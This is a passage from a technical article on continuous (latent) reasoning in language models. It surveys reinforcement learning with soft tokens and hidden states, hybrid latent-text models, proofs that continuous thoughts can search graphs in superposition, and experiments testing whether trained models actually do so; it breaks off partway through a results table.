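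In the toy model with tokens A and B, the average was (0.60, 0.40). Suppose σ is 0.2 and the noise turns the average into (0.70, 0.35). The squared distance is 0.0125, so the first term is about −0.16. If the attempt leads to a correct answer, training adjusts the model so that its average moves closer to (0.70, 0.35). For example, an average of (0.65, 0.35) would raise the term to about −0.03. If the attempt fails, training moves the average away from (0.70, 0.35). Butt and colleagues make 32 attempts at each question and compare the reward for each attempt with the average reward for the other 31, so a correct answer counts for more when most attempts fail.

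During training, the model can treat the sampled vectors as fixed inputs and process them in parallel, as it would words. This allowed Butt and colleagues to train with chains of up to 512 steps. They needed answers that a program could check, but not written solutions.

The experiments used Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After training on school arithmetic with this method, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 77.2% on the same kind of problem, compared with 75.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning with words. After training on harder competition mathematics, it scored 44.5% on that material, compared with 49.1% with words. The method kept the model's attempts more varied. After the arithmetic training, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 97.9% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 94.1% after training with words. The figure was 96.8% before either kind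 of training, so most of the difference arose because training with words made the attempts less varied.

All of these scores come from models that wrote ordinary words during the test. Butt and colleagues found that writing ordinary words generally worked best, even for models trained with soft tokens. They showed that noise makes reinforcement learning possible for continuous inputs, but they did not show that a model answers better when it reasons in them.

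You and colleagues adapted the idea to the unmixed hidden states of Coconut and CODI. They varied the attempts with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. At each step they ran the model four times with different parts switched off and fitted a Gaussian to the mean and spread of the four hidden states. They used this Gaussian to assign a probability to the state that the model fed back. The Gaussian is an approximation, because the states that dropout produces need not follow it. They also trained a small component to determine when to stop, with a limit of twelve thoughts.

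The gains in ordinary accuracy were small. On school arithmetic, Coconut with GPT-2 rose from 34.1% to 35.6%, and CODI with Llama-3.2-1B rose from 55.22% to 55.27%. CODI with GPT-2 gained less than half a percentage point while going from six thoughts to an average of 11.8. Gains were larger when the models had several attempts at each problem. On one easier arithmetic set, the share of problems that Coconut with Llama solved at least once in eight tries rose by 12 percentage points.

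Zou and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the thoughts. Their model alternates between words and latent steps, and its attempts differ only because the words are sampled. Training adjusts the probabilities of those words and reuses the recorded thoughts unchanged. A reward can therefore affect the thoughts only indirectly, through the weights that produce both words and thoughts.

A better score after reinforcement learning does not necessarily come from better latent reasoning. *The Weight of Silence* describes a chess model trained first with a curriculum of latent thoughts and then with reinforcement learning. Interventions on its latent thoughts gave no evidence that the model relied on their content, before or after reinforcement learning.

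### Results at 14 billion parameters

Butt and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion parameters, but fed back averaged embeddings instead of hidden states. Zou and colleagues trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters that feed back their own hidden states through an adapter. The largest has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, though larger unpublished models of this kind may exist. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three mathematics tests with that of other methods applied to the same base model, Qwen3-14B. GRPO and ARPO are reinforcement-learning methods for models that reason in words.

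| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 16.3% | 15.2% | 61.2% |
| Written examples | 30.8% | 31.7% | 83.8% |
| Hybrid examples | 32.5% | 31.7% | 84.2% |
| Words, then GRPO | 40.8% | 42.5% | 87.4% |
| Words, then ARPO | 42.1% | 43.3% | 87.0% |
| Hybrid, with reinforcement learning | 43.3% | 45.8% | 88.2% |

Coconut falls far behind, trailing written examples by more than 22 points on MATH500. Zou and colleagues ran it as a baseline and may have tuned it less carefully than their own method. Their hybrid model scores slightly higher than the written methods, but none of its leads over the better written method in the table exceeds 2.5 points. They give an average 95% confidence interval of ±3.8 points for its mathematics scores, so these results are compatible with no difference in accuracy.

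The hybrid model's lead was larger on tasks that involve tools and web searches. On WebWalker, which tests whether a model can find information by navigating websites, it scored 49.5% against 40.5% for ARPO. Some of this advantage may come from the reward, which includes a bonus for using both a search engine and a Python interpreter. Without the bonus, the 8-billion-parameter version's score on GAIA, a test for general assistants, fell from 43.7% to 38.8%, the same as ARPO's. On WebWalker, it still scored well above ARPO without the bonus.

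Zou and colleagues gave the methods equal training budgets but did not equalize the computation they used to answer. The hybrid model achieved mathematics scores similar to those of comparable text models with up to 54% fewer generation steps. These results don't show how well a text model would do if it were trained to reason in equally few steps.

It is harder to tell whether any frontier developer uses continuous thoughts in its products. Researchers at Meta worked on both Coconut and soft tokens, but their published experiments don't show that Meta deployed either method. Zou and colleagues wrote in 2026 that modern language-model agents still reason in text, but they were describing the field in general, not what each company does internally. A developer that wanted to switch would also need new software. Zou and colleagues had to extend their own training and inference systems because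 existing ones could not mix text and latent steps over several turns.

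## How one vector could hold several branches of a search

Coconut's largest advantage over written reasoning was on ProsQA, the test set with many false branches. Hao and colleagues suggested that a continuous thought might hold several candidate next steps, so the model would not have to choose between them when the search branches. Researchers call this superposition, a term from quantum mechanics. Here it means that the thought is a weighted sum of the candidates' vectors.

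In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved that a very small transformer can search a graph in this way. (This Zhu is not the lead author of the survey on latent reasoning.) They set the network's weights by hand, so the proof shows what continuous thoughts could do but doesn't establish whether trained models do the same.

### The task

The task is a version of ProsQA that lists the graph directly instead of describing it in sentences. The prompt gives the graph's one-way links, or edges, then names two candidate nodes and a starting node, the root. A path leads from the root to exactly one of the candidates, and the model has to identify which.

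An example graph has the edges r→a, r→b, a→c and b→d, where r is the root. The candidates are d and e, and no edge connects to e. Each edge takes three tokens: its source, its target and a marker that closes the edge. With a start token, a question marker, the two candidates, a reasoning marker and the root, the prompt has 18 tokens. The embedding of r, at position 18, is thought zero.

The construction divides every hidden state into four parts. The content part represents one or more tokens, two buffers hold material copied from other positions, and the last part encodes the position. The token embeddings all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so the inner product of a weighted sum of embeddings with any one embedding gives that embedding's weight. An inner product multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. For example, if a is (1, 0, 0),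 b is (0, 1, 0) and c is (0, 0, 1), then the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) contains a with weight 0.6 and b with weight 0.8. Its inner product with b is 0.8, and its inner product with c is 0.

### What the two layers do

The first layer copies information between positions. At the marker that closes b→d, one attention head attends two positions back and copies b into the first buffer, while another attends one position back and copies d into the second. Every edge marker then holds its own source and target. Two more heads copy the candidates to the reasoning marker, and a fifth copies the last thought to the answer marker once the search is over. When a head has nothing to copy, it attends to the start token, which contributes nothing. This works with the standard position encodings, at any length up to a maximum fixed in advance.

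The second layer searches. It compares the current thought with the source stored at each edge marker. If the thought contains *k* nodes and one of them is the edge's source, the edge gets an attention score of

τ / √(3*k*)

where τ is a constant. Otherwise it gets zero. When τ is large, softmax divides almost all the attention equally among the matching edges, and the layer adds their targets to the thought. It checks every edge in the same operation, so following ten branches takes no more passes than following one.

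Two flaws remain after this step. The nodes have unequal weights, and a little attention has leaked to edges that don't match. The feed-forward part removes both by setting every weight above a small threshold to 1 and every other weight to 0. Normalisation then scales the vector back to length 1. After *c* steps the thought is therefore

(1/√|V_c|) × (the sum of the embeddings of all nodes in V_c)

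where V_c is the set of nodes that lie within *c* links of the root, and |V_c| is the number of nodes in it.

### The search on the small graph

On the graph with four edges, the thoughts contain the following nodes:

| Thought | Nodes | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the embedding of r) | r | 1 |
| 1 | r, a, b | 1/√3, about 0.58 |
| 2 | r, a, b, c, d | 1/√5, about 0.45 |

The step from thought 1 to thought 2 shows why the clean-up matters. Thought 1 contains r, a and b, so all four edges match and each gets a quarter of the attention. The stored targets have weight 1/√3 because the edge marker's embedding, the source and the target share a vector of length 1. Each edge therefore adds about 0.14 to its target. Afterwards, r has weight 0.58, a and b have 0.72, the new nodes c and d have 0.14, and e has almost nothing. The threshold in the proof is 1/(4*n*) for a graph with *n* nodes,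 or about 0.04 here. The five nodes above this threshold end up with equal weights.

When the answer marker enters, the first layer copies thought 2 to it, and the second layer copies the candidates d and e from the reasoning marker. The feed-forward part gives each node one point for being in the thought and another for being a candidate. Node d gets two points, while r, a, b, c, e and the answer marker get one each. After normalisation, d has a weight of 2/√10, or about 0.63, and the others have 1/√10, or about 0.32. The output matrix turns these weights into token scores, and the model answers d.

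The thought records which nodes the search has reached, but not how it reached them. If the last two edges were a→d and b→c, thought 2 would be the same vector. Saying that the vector holds "several branches" is therefore slightly generous, because the edges that connect the nodes stay in the prompt.

A model that writes out its reasoning has to choose one branch at the first fork. If it writes a, the only next node is c, which isn't a candidate and leads nowhere, so the model has to detect the dead end, return to r, and write b and then d. If it backtracks correctly, it writes four nodes instead of using two thoughts. A model that could identify b as the right choice from the start would need to write only two nodes, but it would have to plan the whole route before writing the first step.

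The gap widens quickly in larger graphs. In a tree where every node has two children, ten thoughts reach all 2,047 nodes within ten links of the root. A written chain that explores one branch at a time may have to visit most of them.

### The theorem and the comparison with written chains

The theorem applies once the maximum graph size and the maximum input length, including the thoughts, are fixed. Within those limits, a two-layer transformer with a single set of weights can pick the right candidate on every graph. The number of thoughts must exceed the graph's diameter, *D*, which is the largest number of links on a shortest path between two connected nodes, and the width of the vectors must be on the order of the vocabulary size. Extra thoughts don't make the answer wrong, because the set of reached nodes stops growing. On the small graph, thought 3 would equal thought 2.

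Zhu and colleagues compare this with Merrill and Sabharwal's result for written chains, whose length grows with the square of the number of nodes, *n*. About *D* continuous thoughts therefore replace on the order of *n*² written tokens, and *D* is always smaller than *n*.

The best known method for written chains uses *n*² tokens, but a shorter one may exist. Zhu and colleagues leave open the problem of proving a minimum length for written chains, so this comparison doesn't establish a strict separation between the two kinds of reasoning.

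Shorter written chains may be enough, at least with equally wide vectors. A model could write down reached nodes one at a time. One layer could average the embeddings of the nodes written so far, which produces a superposition inside the network. The next layer could find an edge whose source is in that average and whose target is not, and the model would write the target. This would take roughly *n* tokens, which is far fewer than *n*² but, on a bushy graph, still far more than *D*.

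The construction extends the search by one link per thought. If the graph is a single long chain, *D* is *n* − 1, and the construction needs about as many thoughts as there are nodes. A deeper network that joins neighbouring links in parallel is faster because it needs far fewer sequential steps. Continuous thoughts have their clearest advantage on graphs with many branches and short paths.

Other theoretical work also finds advantages for both latent and written reasoning. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) concludes that Coconut and looped transformers allow efficient parallel computation, whereas written reasoning is inherently sequential. But written chains can do approximate counting, because repeated runs with randomly picked words give an estimate of how often something happens.

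*Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning* (Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues, 2026) compares one continuous chain with several written ones. Its method, CoT2, feeds back averages of token embeddings, as Soft Thinking does, but trains the model to use them. In one version, the model samples *K* tokens at each step and feeds back their average, so setting *K* to 1 gives a written chain. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, this version is as powerful as running *K* separate written chains and combining the results.

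### Why training might find this solution

A construction by hand doesn't show whether training would ever produce it. This question is particularly puzzling because Coconut's training data shows only one path per problem. If the written solution goes from r to b to d, the loss rewards the model for predicting b and then d, but not for keeping a or c.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, try to explain this by following a single number, μ, through training. They call it the index-matching logit. It measures how strongly the second layer favours edges whose source is in the current thought. At μ = 0 the layer ignores the edges. As μ rises, the targets of matching edges get higher scores. In their simplified model, the score of a node *v* as the next step is

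score(*v*) = λ × (1 if *v* is already in the thought, otherwise 0) + λ × μ × *d*(*v*)

where *d*(*v*) is the number of edges that lead to *v* from nodes in the thought, and λ is 1 divided by the square root of the number of nodes in the thought. Training changes μ at a rate proportional to

*d*(correct next node) − F(μ)

F(μ) is the average of *d*(*v*) over all nodes, weighted by the softmax probabilities of their current scores. If the correct node has more incoming edges than this average, training raises μ. But a higher μ moves probability towards nodes with many incoming edges, which raises F, and μ stops growing once F equals the correct node's number of incoming edges.

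If we add a fifth edge, b→c, two edges lead to c from thought 1 and only one leads to d, which is still the correct next node. At μ = 0 the average is about 0.79, below the correct node's count of 1, so μ starts to rise. The average reaches 1 when μ is about 0.89, and training stops there. At that point c has a probability of 21%, d has 13% and the unreachable node e has 8%. The model gives more probability to reachable nodes without discarding the correct branch. If μ had gone on to 5, c would be about 18 times as probable as d, only because one more edge leads to it.

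In Zhu and colleagues' account of superposition, the correct node often doesn't have the most incoming edges, so training can't make the model very confident based on edge counts alone, and several nodes keep comparable weights. Under the theorem, μ stays bounded whenever another node has more incoming edges than the correct one. If the correct node has the most or ties for the most, μ grows without limit. This happens in the original four-edge graph, but no branch disappears because c and d each have one incoming edge and get the same score at any μ.

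They also analysed a different loss, which gives credit for any reachable node. Under this loss μ grows without limit, so the weights do not stay even. Because every reachable node counts as correct, training does not penalise putting more weight on the ones with many incoming edges.

The last stage of training has two such numbers. One controls how much of the final thought carries over to the answer, and the other controls how much the model raises the scores of the two candidates. Both raise the reachable candidate's score. In the theory, each number grows without limit, but their ratio settles at a value that also keeps the scores of the other reached nodes below that of the correct answer. The guarantee extends to new problems only if no reached node outweighs the correct candidate by more than any did in the training set.

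The proof greatly simplifies the real process. It assumes that the first layer has already learned to copy and that every earlier thought is already an ideal superposition. The second layer has no feed-forward part and uses linear attention, which uses the matching scores directly instead of applying softmax. The embeddings are again at right angles to each other. The analysis follows one graph with its labels repeatedly shuffled, and this symmetry reduces a matrix of weights to the single number μ. The proof shows that superposition can arise from one demonstration per problem, in a setting chosen to make the mathematics manageable.

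Zhu and colleagues also trained a two-layer network of width 768 on part of ProsQA, with the node labels shuffled. It solved 96.2% of the test problems. They tracked how much more strongly it attended to edges leaving the most recently reached nodes than to other edges. This difference rose during the first stage and levelled off at around 60 after about 125 passes through the data. With a variant of the loss that credits any reachable node, the difference kept rising to much higher values. Both curves have the shape the theory predicts, but the value of 60 isn't comparable with μ because the trained network uses softmax attention.

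The network also learned the second step much faster than the first. During the second stage, before it had ever had to produce more than two thoughts, it already attended to the right edges at the third and fourth. This fits the construction, in which every step is the same operation. The final stage matched the theory less closely, since the two numbers rose together but levelled off after about five passes through the data instead of growing without limit. Zhu and colleagues suggest they levelled off because the thoughts were still changing, whereas the theory holds them fixed.

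This account also assumes that the stages come one at a time. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) goes further and claims that training without such a curriculum is guaranteed to fail, because the model's initial thoughts look nothing like valid reasoning. Coconut's poor scores without its stages are consistent with this. But CODI trains in a single stage and does well on arithmetic, so failure can't be guaranteed for every way of training a latent reasoner without a curriculum.

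Larger models may not learn in this way. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which neither Coconut nor CODI benefited from being given several valid chains for the same problem.

### How many branches fit

Adding more nodes to the sum gives each of them less weight. The weight is 0.45 with five nodes, 0.10 with 100, and 0.022 with 2,047. The attention scores shrink in the same proportion, so τ has to be large enough for the biggest graph the network will process. The thresholds also shrink, and for 1,000 nodes the second layer has to distinguish a real weight from noise at a level of 0.00025. Dense graphs need an even lower threshold than the one in the proof, because the second layer divides its attention among edges rather than nodes. Once there are more than about 2.3 matching edges per node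 of the graph, a newly reached node with a single incoming edge can fall below 1/(4*n*). A smaller threshold and a larger τ would fix this in theory, but would require more precision.

The proof also assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions to keep the tokens at right angles to one another. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* vectors at right angles. The content part and both buffers each need at least one dimension per token, so GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would require vectors with more than 150,000 dimensions, while GPT-2's have 768. Zhu and colleagues point out that the parts could share dimensions if the vectors were only almost at right angles. Networks probably do something similar. Interpretability researchers also call this "superposition", but they mean packing many features into few dimensions rather than holding several reasoning steps at once.

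Vectors that are only nearly at right angles interfere with one another. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√768, or 0.036, instead of 0. When a later layer checks whether a thought contains a particular node, it gets the true weight plus or minus an error of about this size. With five nodes, the error hardly matters. With 50, each node has a weight of 0.14, and two or three of the 50,257 tokens would score about that high by chance without being in the thought. In the tree with 2,047 nodes, the true weight of 0.022 is smaller than the typical error. These figures are rough, because trained embeddings aren't random and the final comparison involves only two candidates. They suggest that the graphs in ProsQA, with 23 nodes on average, are well within GPT-2's capacity, but that the 2,047-node tree is not.

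The amount of information a vector can store grows in proportion to its width, so a wider vector should hold more branches. Gozeten and colleagues tested this on a task that requires search. The model gets a list of numbers and must put a plus or minus sign before each so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. For 2, 1 and 4, the best choice is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. The running totals are −2, −3 and 1.

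Four numbers allow 16 combinations of signs. During training, a continuous thought had to match the average of the running totals along 1, 4, 8 or all 16 of these routes, where each total has its own embedding. One route amounts to an ordinary written chain. Unlike Coconut, the model thus learned directly from the alternatives, which a search program had to supply. The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models, averaged over five runs:

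| Width of the vectors | 1 route | 4 routes | 8 routes | 16 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 55.5% | 64.2% | 67.4% | 55.3% |
| 24 | 70.4% | 88.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| 32 | 84.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

Wider models did better even with one route, so comparisons within each row are better evidence about superposition. At widths of 24 and 32, following several routes helped a lot, and following all 16 did negligible harm. At a width of 16, following all 16 removed the entire gain. After three numbers, there can be eight different running totals, each with one of 55 possible values between −27 and 27. A 16-dimensional space cannot keep 55 embeddings at right angles to one another. The model of width 16 did best with eight routes, half of the possible combinations.

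## Whether trained models search several branches at once

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ProsQA with Coconut, looked for signs that it searches several branches in parallel, and concluded that it does.

### Reading a search tree from Coconut

Hao and colleagues probe the model by ending latent mode early, so that it writes its remaining steps in words. These steps have the form "Every X is a Y", so the first concept the model writes shows where in the graph it continues. They multiply the probabilities of the concept's tokens to get the probability of the whole word. They call this the concept's value, because they interpret it as the model's estimate of how likely that concept is to lead to the answer.

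In the published Coconut example, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. After one thought, "lempus" has the highest value, 0.33. After two thoughts, "rorpus", which is reached from "grimpus", has a value of 0.87. A model that had to write its most probable word after the first step would have chosen "lempus" and then needed to backtrack. GPT-2 trained on written chains reached a dead end on this problem and invented a link, "Every yumpus is a rempus". Coconut wrote a path to an irrelevant node when it resumed writing after one thought, and a correct path when it resumed after two.

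To check whether this was typical, Hao and colleagues added up the values of the top one, two and three candidates for each test problem. After one thought the three totals were clearly different, so the second and third candidates held a substantial share of the probability. After two thoughts the differences were smaller. Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, in which the model follows all branches one link at a time and gradually drops the wrong ones. The model also distinguished correct from incorrect nodes better when the nodes were close to the end of a branch. On this account, continuous thoughts help because they postpone the choice until the candidates are easier to judge. The model also invented links or finished at the wrong node less often when it used more thoughts before writing, which fits this account.

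### Uncertainty or search

These probabilities are not conclusive evidence of parallel search, because every language model produces a probability distribution over next words. An ordinary model that isn't sure how to continue from Alex might also give "lempus" 0.33 and divide the rest among the other three, and that would not count as parallel search. The narrowing after the second thought isn't conclusive either, since any competent predictor becomes more certain as it gets closer to the target.

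The switch from "lempus" to a child of "grimpus" is better evidence, because it shows that the first thought didn't commit the model to "lempus". But the pass that produces the second thought and the pass that reads the end marker can both attend to the whole question, so either could work out a good continuation from it without using any candidates stored in the first thought. The values describe what the model would write after its thoughts, which may differ from what the thoughts contain.

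Convincing evidence of search would have to show that each thought contains several candidates from the same level of the graph, that the next thought contains the candidates one link further on, and that the answer depends on them. The best test would be to delete one branch from a thought and see whether that branch's descendants, and no others, disappear from the next thought. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined the contents of the thoughts in three kinds of model and also removed all the thoughts at once, but they did not delete single branches. Their results differed greatly between the three kinds.

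### Pretrained models given a mixture

With Soft Thinking, the input already contains a superposition. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether it survives through the model's layers by running QwQ-32B on the 500 problems of MATH500, once with ordinary text and once with Soft Thinking. Every 50 steps, they projected the hidden states at five depths onto the vocabulary and calculated the entropy of the resulting distributions. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads. If the model carried several candidates through its layers, Soft Thinking should have given higher entropy than ordinary text. Instead, the two entropy profiles were almost identical, high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the last.

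The two runs produced different chains of reasoning, so a second experiment changed only one input at a time. It replaced a mixture with the embedding of its most probable token and left all earlier inputs unchanged. The hidden states with and without the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

That number is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the mixtures were already close to a single token, with an average entropy of 0.18 nats. Even a model that preserved mixtures perfectly would have scored close to 1. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with equal weights on the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens. In the middle layers, the hidden states still became nearly the same as those for the single most probable token. Since the weights were equal, the model presumably identified that token from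 the context.

Many of the mixtures would have been useless for a search anyway, because they combined punctuation marks or prepositions. A mixture of "(" and "{", for example, reflects uncertainty about formatting rather than about the solution. Soft Thinking also did not improve accuracy in these runs. It scored at most 96.8% on MATH500, compared with at least 97.1% for ordinary text, though it used slightly fewer tokens. With equal weights on three tokens, accuracy fell to 94.0% and the average chain became about a quarter longer.

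Pretraining appears to cause much of the collapse. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of random tokens to Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The entropy dropped sharply in its last layers but stayed high in a copy with random weights. Across checkpoints saved during pretraining, last-layer entropy started near its maximum and fell gradually. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting one particular next token, which does little to encourage keeping a mixture intact.

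In *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, Backour (2026) used mixtures whose meaning is easier to check. One vector was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and Backour asked what colour it was. If the proportions carried over to the answer, red would get 50% and green and blue 25% each. Averaged over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question, red got 99.5%.

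Backour measured the distortion by mixing pairs of words, such as "lava" and "fridge", in varying proportions and checking where the resulting hidden state fell between those for the two pure words. A score of 1 means that the hidden state preserves the proportions exactly, and 0 means that it matches the state for whichever word has more than half the weight. Among the Qwen3.5 models, the score at the last layer fell from 0.63 with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.13 with 27 billion. Untrained networks of the same design scored 0.82 and 0.61, respectively. Three Gemma 4 models showed the same pattern, so the architecture distorts mixtures somewhat, training makes the distortion much worse, and larger models are no better at avoiding it.

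### Why feeding probabilities back makes it worse

Backour also identifies a source of collapse that would remain even if the layers preserved mixtures perfectly. It comes from turning scores into probabilities with softmax and using those probabilities as the next weights. Take a mixture of two tokens, A and B, and let *u* be A's weight minus B's, so that 1 is pure A, −1 is pure B and 0 is an equal mixture. After one step, *u* becomes

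tanh((*b* + *L* × *u*) / 2)

Here *L* measures how differently the model would continue from A and from B, and *b* measures any preference the two continuations share. If *b* is zero, the outcome depends only on whether *L* is above or below 2.

Suppose the model gives A's successor odds of about 55 to 1 over B's after reading A, and the reverse after reading B. Then *L* is 4, and a mixture that starts at 55% A and 45% B reaches 97% A after five steps. If the odds are only 2.7 to 1, *L* is 1, and a mixture of 70% A and 30% B moves to about 52% A and 48% B after three steps. A mixture that starts at 30% A and 70% B ends up almost in the same place, so the mixture soon no longer shows which branch was ahead.

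In 50-step runs with a Qwen and a Gemma model, *L* was above 2 most of the time, which means that small majorities grew. Backour then scaled the measured values of *L* down and found that the behaviour changed at around 2, as predicted. This second result is less independent than it looks, because it comes from running the same formula on the measured values, so the first result is more informative.

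Backour proves that a correction may need at least *K* − 1 numbers that depend on the context to restore the original proportions in a mixture of *K* tokens. This holds if changes in the context can shift the weights independently of one another, which the experiments did not test.

This evidence doesn't establish whether Coconut searches several branches at once. Coconut feeds hidden states back without a softmax, so the feedback problem doesn't arise in the same form. Backour tested only artificial mixtures of embeddings, in models that weren't trained on continuous thoughts. A model with that training might learn to keep several candidates in some other form.

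### Fine-tuned Coconut

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this possibility by training GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models on ProsQA with Coconut's staged curriculum. They then deleted the continuous thoughts and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two candidate answers. The results are for 300 validation problems:

| Pretrained model | Written chain | Coconut | Coconut, thoughts removed |
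|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2 (135 million) | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Removing the thoughts lowers accuracy by at most 1.0 percentage point, so the models can evidently find the answer from the question alone. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-2 reached 95.5% on ProsQA when trained on the same curriculum without any thoughts.

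They also projected GPT-2's thoughts onto the vocabulary and sorted the concepts in each problem into four groups: the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. In a breadth-first search, the next node and its neighbours should have the most probability at first, and the final answer only at the end. In Coconut, the final answer had most of the probability from the first step on. In a GPT-2 trained on written chains, the correct next node was ahead until the last step, as expected. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that Coconut learned a shortcut, in which it works out the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought.

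This can be true even if Hao and colleagues measured their values correctly. They took those values from the text the model wrote when it had to resume writing. The model had been trained to continue a chain from any step, and it can do that from the question. The 0.33 for "lempus" could therefore reflect doubt about which sentence to write next, while the thoughts already contained the answer. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the two groups trained their models separately.

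Vocabulary projection could also have missed candidates that the model stored in some other form. The removal test doesn't have this weakness. If the model answers equally well without the thoughts, it doesn't matter how they store information.

Thoughts may still help on a few problems. Coconut answered 17 of the 500 test problems (3.4%) correctly with its thoughts and incorrectly without them. On these problems, the final answer had only about 25 to 35% of the probability during latent mode, so the model had apparently not settled on it after reading the question.

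The model showed no sign of step-by-step reasoning on ProntoQA either. Before the first thought, it already put about 93% of the probability on the correct label, "True" or "False". That share dropped to about 60% during the thoughts and recovered afterwards.

### Models trained from scratch

The result was different when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small networks from random weights instead of pretrained ones, using a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. The networks learned to name the first node on the path after one thought, the second after two, and so on. In two-layer networks, the thoughts gave most of the probability to the correct next node and its wrong neighbours, and the pattern moved along the path from one thought to the next. This pattern looked much the same in networks that had first learned to write out the chain.

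These networks also needed their thoughts to answer accurately. In one run, a two-layer network scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without. The second score is below the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates, probably because these networks were scored differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues describe comparing the two candidates only for the fine-tuned models, whereas the networks trained from scratch learned to produce a node from the whole vocabulary. If any token counts as a possible answer, 13.8% is well above chance. A network without its thoughts may also name a node near the start of the path, because it learned to name early nodes after few thoughts. That answer would count as wrong even if the network could have distinguished the two candidates.

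The drop of about 80 points therefore can't be compared directly with the drop of at most 1.0 in the fine-tuned models, but it shows that the small network can't give its answer in the usual way without the thoughts. Scoring both kinds of model on the same two-way choice would show how much of the difference remains.

Results also varied from run to run. The next table gives the averages over three runs for networks with 768-dimensional vectors:

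| Layers | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 71.7% | 54.4% |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues write in their conclusion that greater depth doesn't lead to shortcuts, but their appendix contradicts this. In networks with 8 and 12 layers, the final answer appeared early, much as it did in GPT-2, and in the appendix they attribute the smaller gaps to deeper models' ability to extract the answer without thoughts. The averages fit the appendix better. Fine-tuned GPT-2 may therefore take the shortcut partly because it has 12 layers. The two settings also differ in vocabulary size and training schedule, so the shortcut can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

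The spread in the two-layer networks could also be uncertainty. Training rewards a network for dividing its probability among the neighbours when it can't tell which is correct, so the spread alone is weak evidence of search. It would count as search only if the next step used several of the candidates.

Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence that trained models search several branches at once. They trained a two-layer transformer on graph reachability and found that its thoughts encoded several search frontiers (sets of nodes that a search has just reached) at once. The network had seen only the best path for each problem, yet it outperformed a 12-layer transformer that wrote out its steps. During training, its attention to links from newly reached nodes also grew. A breadth-first search needs this attention, and it is harder to explain as uncertainty about the next word. Deleting a single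 branch would still be a more direct test.

### Width and depth

If a thought has to hold many nodes, wider vectors should help more than additional layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found strong support for this in two-layer networks:

| Width of the vectors | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.9% | 62.3% |
| 128 | 67.1% | 60.6% |
| 256 | 75.4% | 27.2% |
| 384 | 91.6% | 57.8% |
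| 768 | 96.7% | 32.0% |

Narrow networks gained little from their thoughts, and adding layers didn't make up for the lack of width. At a width of 64, going from 2 to 12 layers raised accuracy only from 64.9% to 68.3%. The hand-built network in the reachability proof needs three dimensions for each token in the vocabulary, or 120 for a vocabulary of 40, plus some for positions. Trained networks needed two to three times that width before the thoughts made a large difference.

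Another of their comparisons is less persuasive. They made the networks deeper and narrower at the same time, keeping the number of parameters at about 15 million. Accuracy fell from 96.0% with 2 layers and a width of 768 to 72.4% with 12 layers and a width of 320, a decline they attribute to the narrower vectors. But 12-layer networks that kept the full width of 768 did no better, averaging 71.7%. With 8 layers, reducing the width from 768 to 384 lowered accuracy only from 83.4% to 81.6%. The additional layers caused most of the decline in this comparison, perhaps because deeper networks are harder to train in this way.

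### Training the superposition directly

Fine-tuning with Coconut doesn't seem to produce superposition, so *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) makes it the training target. Each continuous thought is trained so that its vocabulary projection matches a chosen mixture of tokens. For the step "5 + 3 = 8", the target gives about 24% to "5", 22% to the plus sign and so on down to 16% for "8". Because the weights decline in token order, the mixture determines the whole step. GPT-2 trained this way scored 48.1% on GSM8k-Aug, compared with 44.1% for written chains of thought.

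This is a superposition in a pretrained model, but all the tokens in the mixture belong to one step of one solution. The arithmetic results show that a thought can learn to represent a whole equation, but they don't show whether it can hold alternative branches.

Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that a sequence of such thoughts can carry out a breadth-first search, with each target an equal mixture of all the frontier nodes. They describe this as parallel search that emerges from serial supervision, but the serial text in their proof lists every frontier node, which Coconut's training examples never do. Like the proof about the hand-built network, theirs shows that suitable thoughts exist, but not that training finds them.

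They tested the method on the plus-and-minus task from the vector-width experiments and on a version of the Game of 24. In this version of the game, the model sees five cards with numbers from 1 to 5 and must decide whether adding, subtracting or multiplying them from left to right can give 24. CoT2 is the earlier method that trains on averages of several routes.

| Method | Plus and minus signs | Game of 24 |
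|---|---|---|
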